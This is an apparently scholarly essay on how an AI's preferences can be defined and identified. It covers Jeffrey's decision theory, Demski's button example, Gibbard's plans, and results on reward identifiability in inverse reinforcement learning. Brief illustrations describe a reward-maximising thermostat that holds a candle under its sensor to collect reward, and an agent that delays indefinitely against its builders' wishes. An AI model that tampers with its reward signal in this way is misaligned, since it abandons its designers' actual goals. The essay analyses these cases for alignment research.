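A critic of the approach pointed out that nobody has a clean definition of "all mathematical structures" or a standard way to weight them against each other. Nesov had raised the problem of definition earlier, when Dai suggested extending human preferences to every structure. He argued that any foundation for mathematics covers only part of what mathematicians could invent, and that the rest, like the physical world, becomes known only through discovery. Dai was sympathetic to this argument. Philosophers who defend a universal ontology of structures also face a choice between formal theories of what a structure is. Hamlin relied on one such theory in an earlier defence of this ontology, but later tried to stay neutral.

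Nesov later replied that an agent does not need a list of structures, because logic lets it reason about whole classes at once. For example, the axioms for an ordering are true of runners in a race and of the whole numbers. Anything that follows from the axioms holds for every ordering, including those that nobody has described. This is a good answer to the demand for a list, but it still leaves the choice of a formal language, which determines what classes the agent can describe.

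The weights matter more for what the agent does. Suppose that in one structure, switching on a heater makes a room comfortable, which is worth 1, and leaving it off keeps the room chilly, which is worth 0. In a second structure, heaters cool rooms, so the results are reversed. If the agent gives the first structure a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*, switching the heater on is worth *w* and leaving it off is worth 1 − *w*. The best action depends only on whether *w* is more than ½. A collection of every structure will include many reversed ones, along with cases like one the critic described, in which every action is followed by every possible consequence.

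Nesov held that the weighting is itself part of preference. Dai similarly suggested that the weights might represent how much a person cares about different parts of reality. But he still entertained the idea that some parts are objectively more real or more important, because some mathematics seems easier to reach than the rest, independently of human minds.

Another participant objected that if people choose how real things are, then a religious believer who gives weight only to universes with a god is right to pray, and technology works only by shared agreement. Nesov replied that people do not choose their weights. The weights belong to the program that makes their decisions, and a believer cannot pick new ones any more than he can pick new laws of physics. Nesov also thought that almost no actual believer has such weights, and that an ordinary believer is making a mistake by his own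 standards. Someone who did have such weights would act as if God existed whatever happened, and no argument or evidence would ever change his mind.

That reply answers the charge that anything goes, but it makes the designer's task harder. If the weights are part of preference, she has to learn them from people who have never considered the question, and she cannot use evidence to correct her mistakes. The critic of "all structures" doubted that human preferences extend to them in any single way, since evolution shaped human decision-making in one definite world. Nesov found the mathematics daunting. He had hoped to limit preference to programs, but his research led him back to the harder version, and he expected that someone would have to find a simpler understanding. A more recent critic doubted that any practical agent could form preferences over a mathematical multiverse, and predicted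 that agents that care only about our universe would outcompete those with such preferences.

### Reward received through an input channel

An agent's sensory input is a much smaller domain. AIXI's input at each step includes a number, its reward, and AIXI tries to make the total as large as possible. It gives each program that fits its past inputs and actions a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each program predicts the future rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₘ that a plan would bring, so AIXI can score the plan by adding up

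2^−ℓ × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ)

over all the programs.

Suppose only two programs are left. One describes rooms and is 10 bits long, and the other describes particles and is 12 bits long. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters. The room program has four times the weight of the particle program, or 80% of the total. If the room program predicts a reward of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the particle program predicts the opposite, then "on" has an expected reward of 0.8 and "off" 0.2. An experiment then rules out the room program, so AIXI switches to "off" and keeps collecting reward. The two programs have no objects in common, but both predict numbers on the same reward channel, so AIXI avoids the crash that stopped Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot.

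The drawback becomes clear if a designer gives the thermostat AIXI's goal, with a reward of 1 for each "warm" reading and 0 for each "cold" one. As before, the thermostat reads "warm" half the time in a comfortable room and always in a stifling one. The designer still values a comfortable room at 1, a stifling one at ½ and a chilly one at 0.

| What the thermostat does | Average reward | Average value to the designer |
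|---|---|---|
| Moves the room back and forth between comfortable and stifling | ¾ | ¾ |
| Leaves the heater on | 1 | ½ |
| Leaves the heater off and holds a candle under the sensor | 1 | 0 |

The thermostat's reward rule scores a stifling room no higher than a candle, and it scores both higher than what the designer wants. Even if she adds sensors or writes a subtler rule, any rule that uses only the inputs must give the same score to different situations that produce the same inputs.

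De Blanc found the reward-based approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about the changes it makes to its surroundings, and reward is only a proxy for those changes. He wanted to put the builders' goals into the utility function rather than into an external system that the agent might manipulate. He accepted that people and other animals rely partly on reward.

### Values that attach to propositions

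Stating values over beliefs need not give an agent a reason to deceive itself, even if it could try to do so as easily as it could tamper with a sensor. In the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, value attaches to a proposition being true. "The room is comfortable" and "I believe that the room is comfortable" are different propositions, and an agent can value the first highly and the second hardly at all.

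Jeffrey's theory was an alternative to that of the statistician Leonard Savage, which distinguishes between acts, states of the world and consequences. An act in Savage's theory is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent has to rank all such functions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two theories, gives the example of an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. The agent has to rank this act even if she is sure that nothing could connect the weather to either event. The philosopher John Broome describes the Bolker–Jeffrey theory as radically different from Savage's.

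In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the agent needs only a probability and a value for each. Suppose that exactly one of the propositions B₁, B₂, … must be true. The value of a proposition A is then

V(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ|A) · V(A and Bᵢ),

where P(Bᵢ|A) is the probability of Bᵢ given A.

Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a ring. She thinks that if she buys it, there is a 90% chance the stone is a diamond, which she would value at 10, and a 10% chance it is glass, which she would value at −20. The value of "I buy the ring" is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. She could also divide the possibilities more finely. If she gives a 30% chance to a large diamond worth 16 and a 60% chance to a small one worth 7, the value is 0.3 × 16 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The result does not depend on how she divides the possibilities, provided that the value of each possibility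 is the probability-weighted average of the values of the cases she divides it into.

The rule for fitting them together concerns propositions that can't both be true. The value of "X or Y" has to be the average of the values of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities:

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Someone who prefers one museum to another should therefore rank "I visit one or the other" between the two. The formula for V(A) follows because A is equivalent to "A and B, or A and not B". V(A) is thus the average of the values of those two cases, weighted by their probabilities divided by P(A), which are P(B|A) and P(not B|A). Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated a theorem on when numerical probabilities and values exist that represent an agent's preferences. Without further assumptions, the same preferences can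 fit more than one combination of probabilities and values, so preferences alone may not be enough to separate an agent's beliefs from her values.

*Subjective Naturalism* lists two advantages of the theory over Savage's. The theory can include every proposition the agent can consider, even those about herself, such as "I will pick up the pen", and it can leave out everything she regards as impossible. It also has no basic level of description, because the agent can always make a proposition more specific. This matters for the ontology problem because a chemist who has never heard of neutrons can value "this is a diamond" without first finding out what diamonds are ultimately made of.

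Excluding impossible propositions causes a problem in counterfactual mugging, as one commenter on the post pointed out. Once the AI is certain that the coin has landed heads, it no longer considers the proposition "the coin landed tails". Paying then loses $100 and gains nothing, so it refuses. An AI that had always reasoned this way would average $100, whereas one that paid would average $5,050. One co-author regarded the restriction on counterfactuals as a virtue, since much useful counterfactual reasoning can be recast as learning for similar future choices. That works for repeated choices but does not explain why anyone should pay in a mugging that will happen only once.

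### Demski's argument against utility over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski used Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he called reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the utility function must include a way to detect them in arrangements of quarks. Demski suspected that many of his colleagues assumed something like this without saying so.

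Demski proposed starting from the agent instead. People infer quarks from experience just as they infer tables and chairs, so a theory of preference need not treat quarks as more basic. It also does not need complete worlds, because the agent only has to evaluate propositions it can think about. Ben Pace, who reviewed the post, said he had held the view Demski criticized. He imagined waking up in Harry Potter's world and thought he would still know how to act there, which suggested that his way of reasoning did not depend on a particular physics.

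Demski's main example is a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A history of this world is an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program can calculate the utility by reading the string until it finds a 1, but if every digit is 0, it reads forever. Stopping after a million digits would not help, because a string whose first 1 is the next digit would get −10 instead of 10. No program can calculate this utility function, so reductive utility rules out a preference that seems intelligible.

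An agent with Jeffrey's kind of values needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, so it does not have to read the whole string. It revises this probability as the days pass. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press, ¼ that it will press on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
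|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each figure can be calculated in one line of arithmetic, although the utility of the whole history is uncomputable. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent would press it immediately.

Demski preferred a version based on logical induction, a theory of how to hold beliefs about mathematical questions before settling them. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that no reasonably simple betting strategy could exploit for unlimited gain. Utility is then another quantity the agent is uncertain about, rather than a function. Demski acknowledged that if delay brings a real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. Its beliefs would be coherent throughout, but the people who built it might strongly object, and he counted this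 as an alignment problem.

A second reviewer agreed that the ontology problem was real but thought Jeffrey's theory offered only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would need to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer also saw no need to give up utility functions. The infra-Bayesian physicalism research programme keeps them, with some caveats, but replaces ordinary expected values with a different kind.

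The same reviewer replied to the button example with a variant. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day *n* exactly when this program halts after *n* steps. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of days by running programs for that long. But the probability that the button is *ever* pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate, so the agent cannot compute its expected utility even at the start. Demski's agent could compute its expected utility because its probabilities were unusually simple.

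Demski later conceded that he had combined three separate points. The first two were that beliefs and values can each apply to propositions without complete worlds, and the third was about computability. He also agreed with a commenter that he had shown only that a plausibly more useful alternative to utility functions exists, and had not made a case against them. He said Jeffrey had reached most of the insights decades earlier. The reply about random programs weakens only the point about computability, which matters least here. A designer worried about neutrons needs values that don't depend on a final physics, and Jeffrey's theory lets her state them.

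### When the stock of propositions changes

The theory has no rule for what she should do when she learns about neutrons. Its rules apply to a fixed collection of propositions, and "this diamond is made of carbon-14" was not in her collection before. Suppose she values a diamond at 10 and now thinks a particular one has a 90% chance of being ordinary carbon and a 10% chance of being carbon-14. If she keeps the value of 10 for "this is a diamond", her values for the two kinds of diamond must average 10, weighted by those probabilities.

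| Value if ordinary carbon | Value if carbon-14 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | −8 | 10 |

All three rows satisfy the rules. In the first she doesn't care about isotopes, and in the last she would give something up to avoid carbon-14. The rules also don't require her to keep the value of 10, which she chose before she knew that a diamond could be radioactive. She can use Jeffrey's theory to work out which new values would be consistent with the old ones, but she has to choose among them herself.

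A proposition can also lose its value entirely, because the averaging formula divides by the proposition's probability and is undefined when that probability is zero. Suppose a man values "the ghosts in this house are happy" at 50. As he comes to doubt that there are any ghosts, the value can stay at 50 however small the probability becomes, though it affects his choices less and less. Once he is certain there are none, the value is undefined. He might be content to forget the ghosts, or he might decide that he had always cared about the people they used to be and start looking after their graves. The theory can represent his new value once he has settled on it, but it has no rule for getting from the old value to the new one.

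## Whether agreement in every epistemic state picks out a definite preference

Nesov's agreement criterion would cover the man who stops believing in ghosts, because his preference includes what he should do in his epistemic state after losing the belief. This helps only if there is a definite fact about what he should do in that state, and whpearson's objection about paperclips is the strongest reason to doubt that there is.

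If an epistemic state covers an agent's whole mind, including what it wants, then any agent in the epistemic state of a paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants only paperclips, would make paperclips. Any two agents would act the same way when in the same epistemic state, so agreement in every epistemic state couldn't help a designer tell whether her machine has the right preference.

### Three ways to read the criterion

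Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "agree on what should be done" means. Let A and B be agents and *e* an epistemic state.

- **Behavior:** A and B have the same preference if, for every *e*, A would do in *e* what B would do in *e*.
- **Judgment:** A and B have the same preference if, for every agent C and every state C could be in, A and B judge alike what C should do.
- **Implication:** A and B have the same preference if, for every *e*, unlimited computation would derive the same recommendation from A's preference as from B's.

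The behavior reading fails, as whpearson said. If *e* is a whole mind, putting A into *e* replaces everything that made her A. A designer could avoid this by letting *e* contain only evidence, such as the reading "warm", so that different agents can respond to it differently. But the designer would then be comparing what agents do, so the thermostat with the faulty multiplication routine would no longer share a preference with a working one.

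The judgment reading came from whpearson, who imagined a function that takes two agents and returns what the first thinks the second should do and think. For example, two people will roughly agree on what a dog should do, given what the dog knows. Nesov initially preferred to compare A's verdict about A with B's verdict about B. Taken literally, that comparison wrongly treats two identical thermostats as disagreeing when one has just read "cold" and the other "warm", because one should switch its heater on and the other should switch it off. After the paperclip objection, Nesov said that a person and a paperclip maximiser disagree about what the machine should do when it is in a given state. whpearson pointed out that this was what his function compared, and Nesov accepted it as an informal explanation.

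This avoids the collapse because A remains herself while she judges. She can know everything about the machine's mind and still think it should stop making paperclips. But her judgment also depends on her beliefs, which is why whpearson worried about judges with crude ontologies.

For example, a medieval physician and a modern doctor may both want a patient with an infected wound to live. If they were asked what a nurse with modern textbooks should do, the physician would recommend bleeding the patient and the doctor would recommend antibiotics. On the judgment reading they have different preferences, although they differ only in what they know about medicine. If, as Nesov replies, all programs work only with their own computations, the two recommendations can be compared, but the physician's is still mistaken.

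whpearson asked whether the judges would need infinite resources, which leads to the implication reading. The nurse's epistemic state now supplies the facts, and the physician supplies only his preference. This fits Nesov's account of preference as what someone would want on reflection, but it assumes a good deal. It must be possible to separate the physician's preference from the rest of his mind, even though Nesov had put the whole mind into the epistemic state. That preference must also apply to states he could never be in, including those of a paperclip maximiser, and reflection must lead to a single recommendation whatever order he considers the arguments in.

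Given those assumptions, the criterion is a sound test of whether two preferences are the same, just as two mathematical functions are the same if they give the same output for every input. But the criterion doesn't explain what makes a particular function the physician's preference.

There is also no general way to apply the test, as Nesov expected. Suppose one thermostat always switches its heater on. A second thermostat, after its *n*th reading, runs an unrelated program for *n* steps, then switches its heater off if the program has finished and on if it hasn't. The thermostats agree in every epistemic state if and only if the program never finishes. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, so none can determine whether two arbitrary agents always agree. A designer who tested these two thermostats on longer and longer histories would eventually find any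 disagreement, but no number of agreements would prove that they always agree.

But the program either finishes or it doesn't, so there is a fact about whether the thermostats agree. Uncomputability therefore limits what designers can check, but it doesn't make preference indefinite.

### Plans for being someone else

Gibbard, a philosopher, had already developed a similar idea in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), which the 2010 discussion does not cite. He treats judgments about what people ought to do as something like plans. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2006), he says that thinking what I ought to do amounts to thinking what to do. On his view, a judgment about what someone else ought to do is a plan for what to do if I were that person.

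In *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Daskal (2009) explains why the other person's identity has to be part of the case. Suppose Jeremy plans to take a drink if he is in a thirsty man's shoes, and Alice plans not to. If each is planning for being themselves in a situation like the man's, the plans are compatible, because Jeremy can drink and Alice can abstain. They disagree only if both are planning for being that very man.

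Gibbard's approach avoids whpearson's collapse in the same way as the judgment reading. Daskal discusses Gibbard's example of Socrates in prison, choosing whether to drink hemlock or flee Athens. Socrates' wife Xanthippe can plan to flee if she is Socrates, with all his convictions, even if a man with those convictions would drink the hemlock. She makes the plan as herself, without predicting what she would do after turning into him.

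But Xanthippe may want to correct for her own errors, so she must decide whose reflection to trust. Gibbard suggests looking for people who can be trusted and planning as they would. Suppose an idealised Socrates, who has considered everything relevant calmly and repeatedly, would drink, while an idealised Xanthippe would flee. Xanthippe may trust the idealised Socrates about what to *plan* for the case of being Socrates, and conclude that she should plan to drink, but trust her own idealised self about what to *do*, and conclude that she should flee. Gibbard accepts that the two answers can differ. Daskal objects that any reason to defer to the idealised Socrates about planning is equally a reason to defer to him about acting.

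The implication reading faces the same choice. If A always defers to an idealised version of the agent in *e*, she will endorse making paperclips whenever *e* belongs to an ideal paperclip maximiser. B will do the same, and the collapse returns. To avoid this, A must still rely at least partly on her own reflection when she judges minds very unlike hers.

Daskal also notes that a plan can be useless to the person who must follow it. If Xanthippe's plan for being Socrates is "defer to an idealised version of my actual self", Socrates can't tell whose self that is. Daskal compares this plan to the advice "buy low, sell high". Similarly, "heat the room when it is chilly" is no use to a thermostat that can't sense the room's temperature.

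The agreement criterion should adopt a refinement from Gibbard. When someone prefers two options equally and above all others, she has to pick one, but her pick expresses no preference between them. If agreement required making the same pick, two shoppers who took different tins of the same soup would count as having different preferences. In Gibbard's terms, an option is okay if she rules out preferring any alternative, and she ought to take it if nothing else is okay. Agents should therefore count as agreeing when they consider the same options okay.

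Ordinary people haven't planned for most situations. Morton explains in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* that Gibbard's arguments use "hyperstates". A hyperstate is a consistent extension of a person's present state of mind that contains a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Many hyperstates can extend the same state of mind. The chemist who has never heard of neutrons could consistently go on to treat a carbon-14 diamond as being as good as any other, or to refuse it. If her present state of mind allows both, she has no commitment either way. Nesov needs reflection to select one extension, or at least a group that agrees about the diamond.

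### What agreement can fix about utility

Suppose each agent has a preference that covers every case, and the epistemic state supplies the probabilities. Agreement in every epistemic state then fixes an agent's utilities almost completely, provided the states are varied enough.

Suppose two designers both assign a utility of 0 to a chilly room and 1 to a comfortable one, but one assigns 0.4 to a stifling room and the other assigns 0.6. They agree on every choice between rooms they can have for certain, and on what the original thermostat should do after either reading.

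The two designers disagree when choosing between a stifling room and a coin toss that gives either a comfortable room or a chilly one. The toss is worth 0.5 to both, so the designer who values a stifling room at 0.4 takes the toss and the one who values it at 0.6 takes the room. Changing the odds would reveal each designer's exact value, because someone who is indifferent between a stifling room and a gamble with a 40% chance of comfort must value the stifling room at 0.4 on this scale.

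No choice can determine the scale of the utilities. Doubling the first designer's utilities and adding 3 gives 3 for chilly, 3.8 for stifling and 5 for comfortable. The coin toss is now worth 4, and she still prefers it to the stifling room. In general, replacing a utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, changes every expected utility from E to *a*E + *b*, so their order stays the same. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if they are related in this way.

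The argument also assumes a particular rule for combining probabilities and utilities. Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, notes that economists usually take preference as basic and treat the expected utility principle as an implicit definition of utility. But expected utility has a causal and an evidential version, and each yields its own notion of preference. In Newcomb's problem, two agents with the same beliefs and the same desire for money can disagree about whether to take the second box because they use different versions. Schwarz sees no need to choose between the two notions, but a designer who wants to know what "should be done" in every epistemic state must either choose one or treat the decision rule as part of the preference.

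### Beliefs and values that fit the same choices

Agreement fixes utilities only if something else has already fixed the probabilities. Clara and Dan are each packing one item for a trip. An umbrella is worth something only if it rains, and sunglasses only if it is sunny.

| | Chance of rain | Umbrella's value in rain | Weighted value | Chance of sun | Sunglasses' value in sun | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
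| Clara | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Clara and Dan both pack sunglasses, which have twice the expected value of the umbrella for each of them. Clara thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Dan expects rain but cares a great deal about having sunglasses if he is wrong. Any other positive probabilities would fit the same choices if each value were adjusted to keep probability times value the same.

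Clara and Dan will make the same choice after any forecast, as long as they agree on how strongly each piece of evidence favours rain. Suppose they hear a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before sun. Clara's chance of rain rises to 0.8, so the umbrella is worth 0.8 to her and the sunglasses 0.4. Dan's rises to about 0.94, so the umbrella is worth about 0.59 to him and the sunglasses 0.29. Both now pack the umbrella, again by a ratio of two to one.

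A machine that only copied Clara's and Dan's choices would not need to tell them apart, but one with better weather data would. If its data give a 0.75 chance of rain, then under Clara's values the umbrella is worth 0.75 and the sunglasses 0.5, so it should pack the umbrella. Under Dan's values, the umbrella is worth about 0.47 and the sunglasses 1.25, so it should pack the sunglasses.

The agreement criterion can therefore distinguish Clara from Dan only if their starting probabilities belong to the epistemic state. In that case, a judge can ask what each one's values recommend when the chance of rain is 0.75. If the starting probabilities belong to the preference instead, the criterion treats Clara and Dan as the same. Nesov later defined preference as separate from initial probabilities, but this definition gives no way to find the boundary between them in a real mind.

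Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse case, in which the values are known and the beliefs are not. Batra asks whether an observer who knows an agent's best actions for every reward in some large class can infer the agent's transition probabilities, which are its beliefs about what each action leads to.

Different models of the world can make the same actions best. Suppose one model gives a room a 0.7 chance of being warm at the next step if the heater is on and 0.2 if it is off, whatever the room is like now. Another model gives 0.8 and 0.3. In both, turning the heater on adds 0.5 to the chance of warmth. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, the extra 0.1 raises the value of every option equally, so the same actions are always best under both models. Batra describes all such cases exactly. For a model with *n* states, *m* actions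 in each and no zero probabilities, the models that can't be told apart from it in this way locally form a family with *n*(*n* − 1) dimensions, out of *mn*(*n* − 1) for all models. For the heater, that is two dimensions out of four.

Rewards that also depend on the next state reveal much more. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it switches the heater on and the room turns out warm, and 0.75 if it leaves the heater off. Switching on is worth 0.7 under the first model, so an agent using that model leaves the heater off. It is worth 0.8 under the second, so an agent using that one switches it on. Batra proves that choices under such rewards determine the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. Agreement about every goal can therefore nearly fix beliefs if the goals are detailed enough, though agreement about a single goal does not.

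### Which reward functions agree

Reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward over time. Researchers in this field have worked out exactly how far agreement determines an agent's goals in a simpler setting, where the agent observes the state of its environment directly. A reward function *R* gives a number to each step from a state *s*, through an action *a*, to a next state *s*′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and a policy specifies what to do in each state.

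Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can assign any number Φ(*s*) to each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

without changing which policies are best. For example, a traveller can go straight from home to a museum or stop at a café on the way. Let γ be 0.9, and give the café a potential of 10 and the other places 0. Going from home to the café now earns an extra 9, and going from the café to the museum earns 10 less. The second change comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. Over any complete history, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount.

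They also showed that any other change, apart from a positive linear transformation, may make the best policy worse unless the designer assumes more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem with that qualification. It adds that single steps around a loop can earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

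Agreement about the best policy is weaker than agreement about the whole ranking of policies, as it was for the thermostat's strategies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies unchanged in a given environment. A designer can choose a new value for every state and then adjust the rewards freely, so long as the best actions achieve those values and the others fall short, whether slightly or disastrously. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if a fixed extra reward never changes the best policies, whatever reward function it is added to, then it never changes the ranking either.

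*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves which reward functions rank policies identically in a given environment. They can differ by a potential, by a positive scale factor, and by a redistribution of reward among next states that keeps each action's expected reward the same. Suppose switching on a heater is equally likely to leave a room comfortable or stifling. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for a comfortable room and 0 for a stifling one expects ½ from switching it on, and so does an agent with the opposite rewards, so the two rank policies identically. But a better heater that made the room comfortable nine times in ten would be worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0.1 to the second.

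| What two reward functions agree on | How they can still differ |
|---|---|
| The best policies in one environment | New state values, and any rewards that keep the same actions best |
| The ranking of all policies in one environment | Potential, positive scale, and redistribution among next states |
| The ranking of all gambles over histories from each starting state | Potential and positive scale |

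The last row comes from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). It corresponds to the result about utilities, because adding a potential shifts the total reward from a given starting state by a constant. But the constant can differ between starting states, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that a suitable potential can reverse the ranking of two sets of prospects that begin in different states. So agreement about what to do from a chilly room and from a comfortable one doesn't determine which room is better to start in.

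Similar limits hold under other assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents that choose better actions more often but not always, and describes every reward function that produces the same choice probabilities. One of them is the logarithm of those probabilities. If an agent switches on 80% of the time and off 20%, rewards of log 0.8 and log 0.2 reproduce its behavior exactly, without referring to any goal it might have. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit to much more general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that more data from the same environment doesn't help. A reward that depends only on the present state can be determined up to a constant, but only when the environment's transitions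 rule out every other potential.

Varying the environment does help, which supports Nesov's insistence on *every* epistemic state. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave differences unresolved that matter in another. In its example of two layouts, a reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned in the other may not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method for choosing the environments where an expert's demonstrations will be most informative. The learned reward transfers to all the environments the method can choose from, but it can be biased in new ones that test something the others didn't.

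If the traveller's discount factor were 0.89, the café's potential would add 9 − 8.9 = 0.1 to that route instead of cancelling. A potential of 10,000 would add 100, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor or the transition probabilities change even slightly, a reward that fitted perfectly before can be as wrong as their measure allows. Those theorems also assume a constant discount rate. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point to evidence that people's discount rates aren't constant, in which case behavior is generally not enough to identify even the best policy.

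A counterexample in the longer of those 2024 papers shows that two agents can rank policies identically in every possible environment and still value outcomes differently. In it, a lamp is either green or red, and pressing a button gives a reward only while the lamp is green. After such a press, one agent gets 1 if the lamp stays green and ½ if it turns red, while the other gets ½ if it stays green and 1 if it turns red. In any given environment, each such press is worth a fixed positive amount on average to each agent. Both agents therefore rank policies by how much they press the button while the lamp is green, with earlier presses counting for more, so their rankings agree in every environment.

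They would disagree if they could choose the lamp's color after a single press, with no further presses. They can't make that choice under any policy, because the same action leads to both colors. Someone who defines preference by agreement can reply that a difference is not a difference in preference if no available action could reveal it. That reply depends on the available actions staying the same, but a machine built to act for a person may be able to do things that she cannot.

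## Whether such a preference can be read off a person or a machine

A designer who accepts the agreement criterion knows what it would mean for her machine to share a person's preference, but she still has to find out what that preference is. In 2010 Wei Dai pressed Nesov on how anyone could do this. They didn't settle the matter, but researchers have since defined the difficulty more precisely and begun to elicit preferences from language models, which can answer far more questions than any person would sit through.

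### What a strategy leaves out

Wei Dai's objection about limited computing power and faulty hardware applies to any method that looks only at behavior. Suppose one thermostat works perfectly, scores a stifling room at 0.8, and switches its heater on after either reading. Another scores a stifling room at 0.5 but also switches its heater on after either reading, because its multiplication routine is faulty. Both follow the same strategy, so no experiment on their inputs and outputs could show which one is making a mistake.

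Nesov replies that an agent with human preferences would worry about its own hardware. This explains why a machine might guard against future faults, move safely to a better computer, and avoid calculations that are themselves morally harmful, such as detailed simulations of torture. But it doesn't address a machine that has copied the faulty thermostat's error as though it were a preference, which would protect its hardware so that it could keep overheating the room.

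The same gap lay behind Wei Dai's worry about an endless regress of simulated people. Another reader shared the worry, because Nesov had talked of representing a preference in terms of inputs and outputs, which sounded like recording a person's strategy. Nesov agreed that copying a strategy would be pointless, and suspected that somebody would have to look inside the person. But the reader pointed out that Nesov hadn't described any analysis that would derive a person's preference from their program.

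### Writing values down, and checking an extracted preference

Wei Dai asked why extracting our values should be any easier than writing them down ourselves. Nesov thought people know they can't write them down by hand, because human values contain too much detail. Wei Dai accepted that they contain a lot of information, but not that anyone has to extract all of it. He imagined someone who has the full complexity of human values but would give up all her other goals to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. A machine with that one value could give her what she most wanted. He asked how we know that our own values are not like hers.

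Nesov didn't rule out that a simplified definition could be good enough, but he asked how anyone would know that a particular one was. Judging it would take a more precise moral judge than a human, and people who had such a judge would no longer need the simplified definition. This is a strong reason not to trust a short list, but it applies equally to an extracted preference. Wei Dai objected in another thread that a subtle bug in the theory or the code could corrupt the extracted preference without anyone knowing.

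Nesov didn't expect to produce a result that people could look over. He wanted a system that would take in the required preference from its surroundings, and he wanted its designers to understand the construction itself, probably with the help of simple examples, rather than debug it on a mass of incomprehensible data. Wei Dai asked whether the examples would be as simple as a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. Nesov had no idea, and suspected that an atom might be no simpler than a person, since an observer who keeps investigating either will keep finding more detail. He thought the simple examples would have to come from a closed world, such as a computer model cut off from the outside. Wei Dai still wasn't sure whether he had received the assurance he wanted.

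Closed worlds allow a test of methods for extracting preferences. Someone who builds a thermostat knows what she built it to prefer, so she can check whether a method finds that preference. A method that passes may still rely on assumptions about error that hold for thermostats but not for people.

### Goals and irrationality that fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that some such assumption is unavoidable. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all her biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every state, so neither more observation nor watching her in other environments can help.

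Suppose a woman can take either a diamond ring or a glass one, and takes the diamond. At least three pairs of planner and reward function predict this choice perfectly.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for diamond | Reward for glass | What a machine maximising her reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Diamond |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Glass |
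| Indifferent | Takes the diamond whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

The same three explanations can be given for her whole life. The rational one assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else, and the anti-rational one reverses the signs. The indifferent one has a planner that ignores rewards, and with that planner any reward function fits her behavior.

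A machine that doesn't know which explanation is right can't hedge very well either. Suppose each ring could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If the machine brings the diamond, she might value it at −1 and the glass at 1, a loss of 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier, more general theorem that every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

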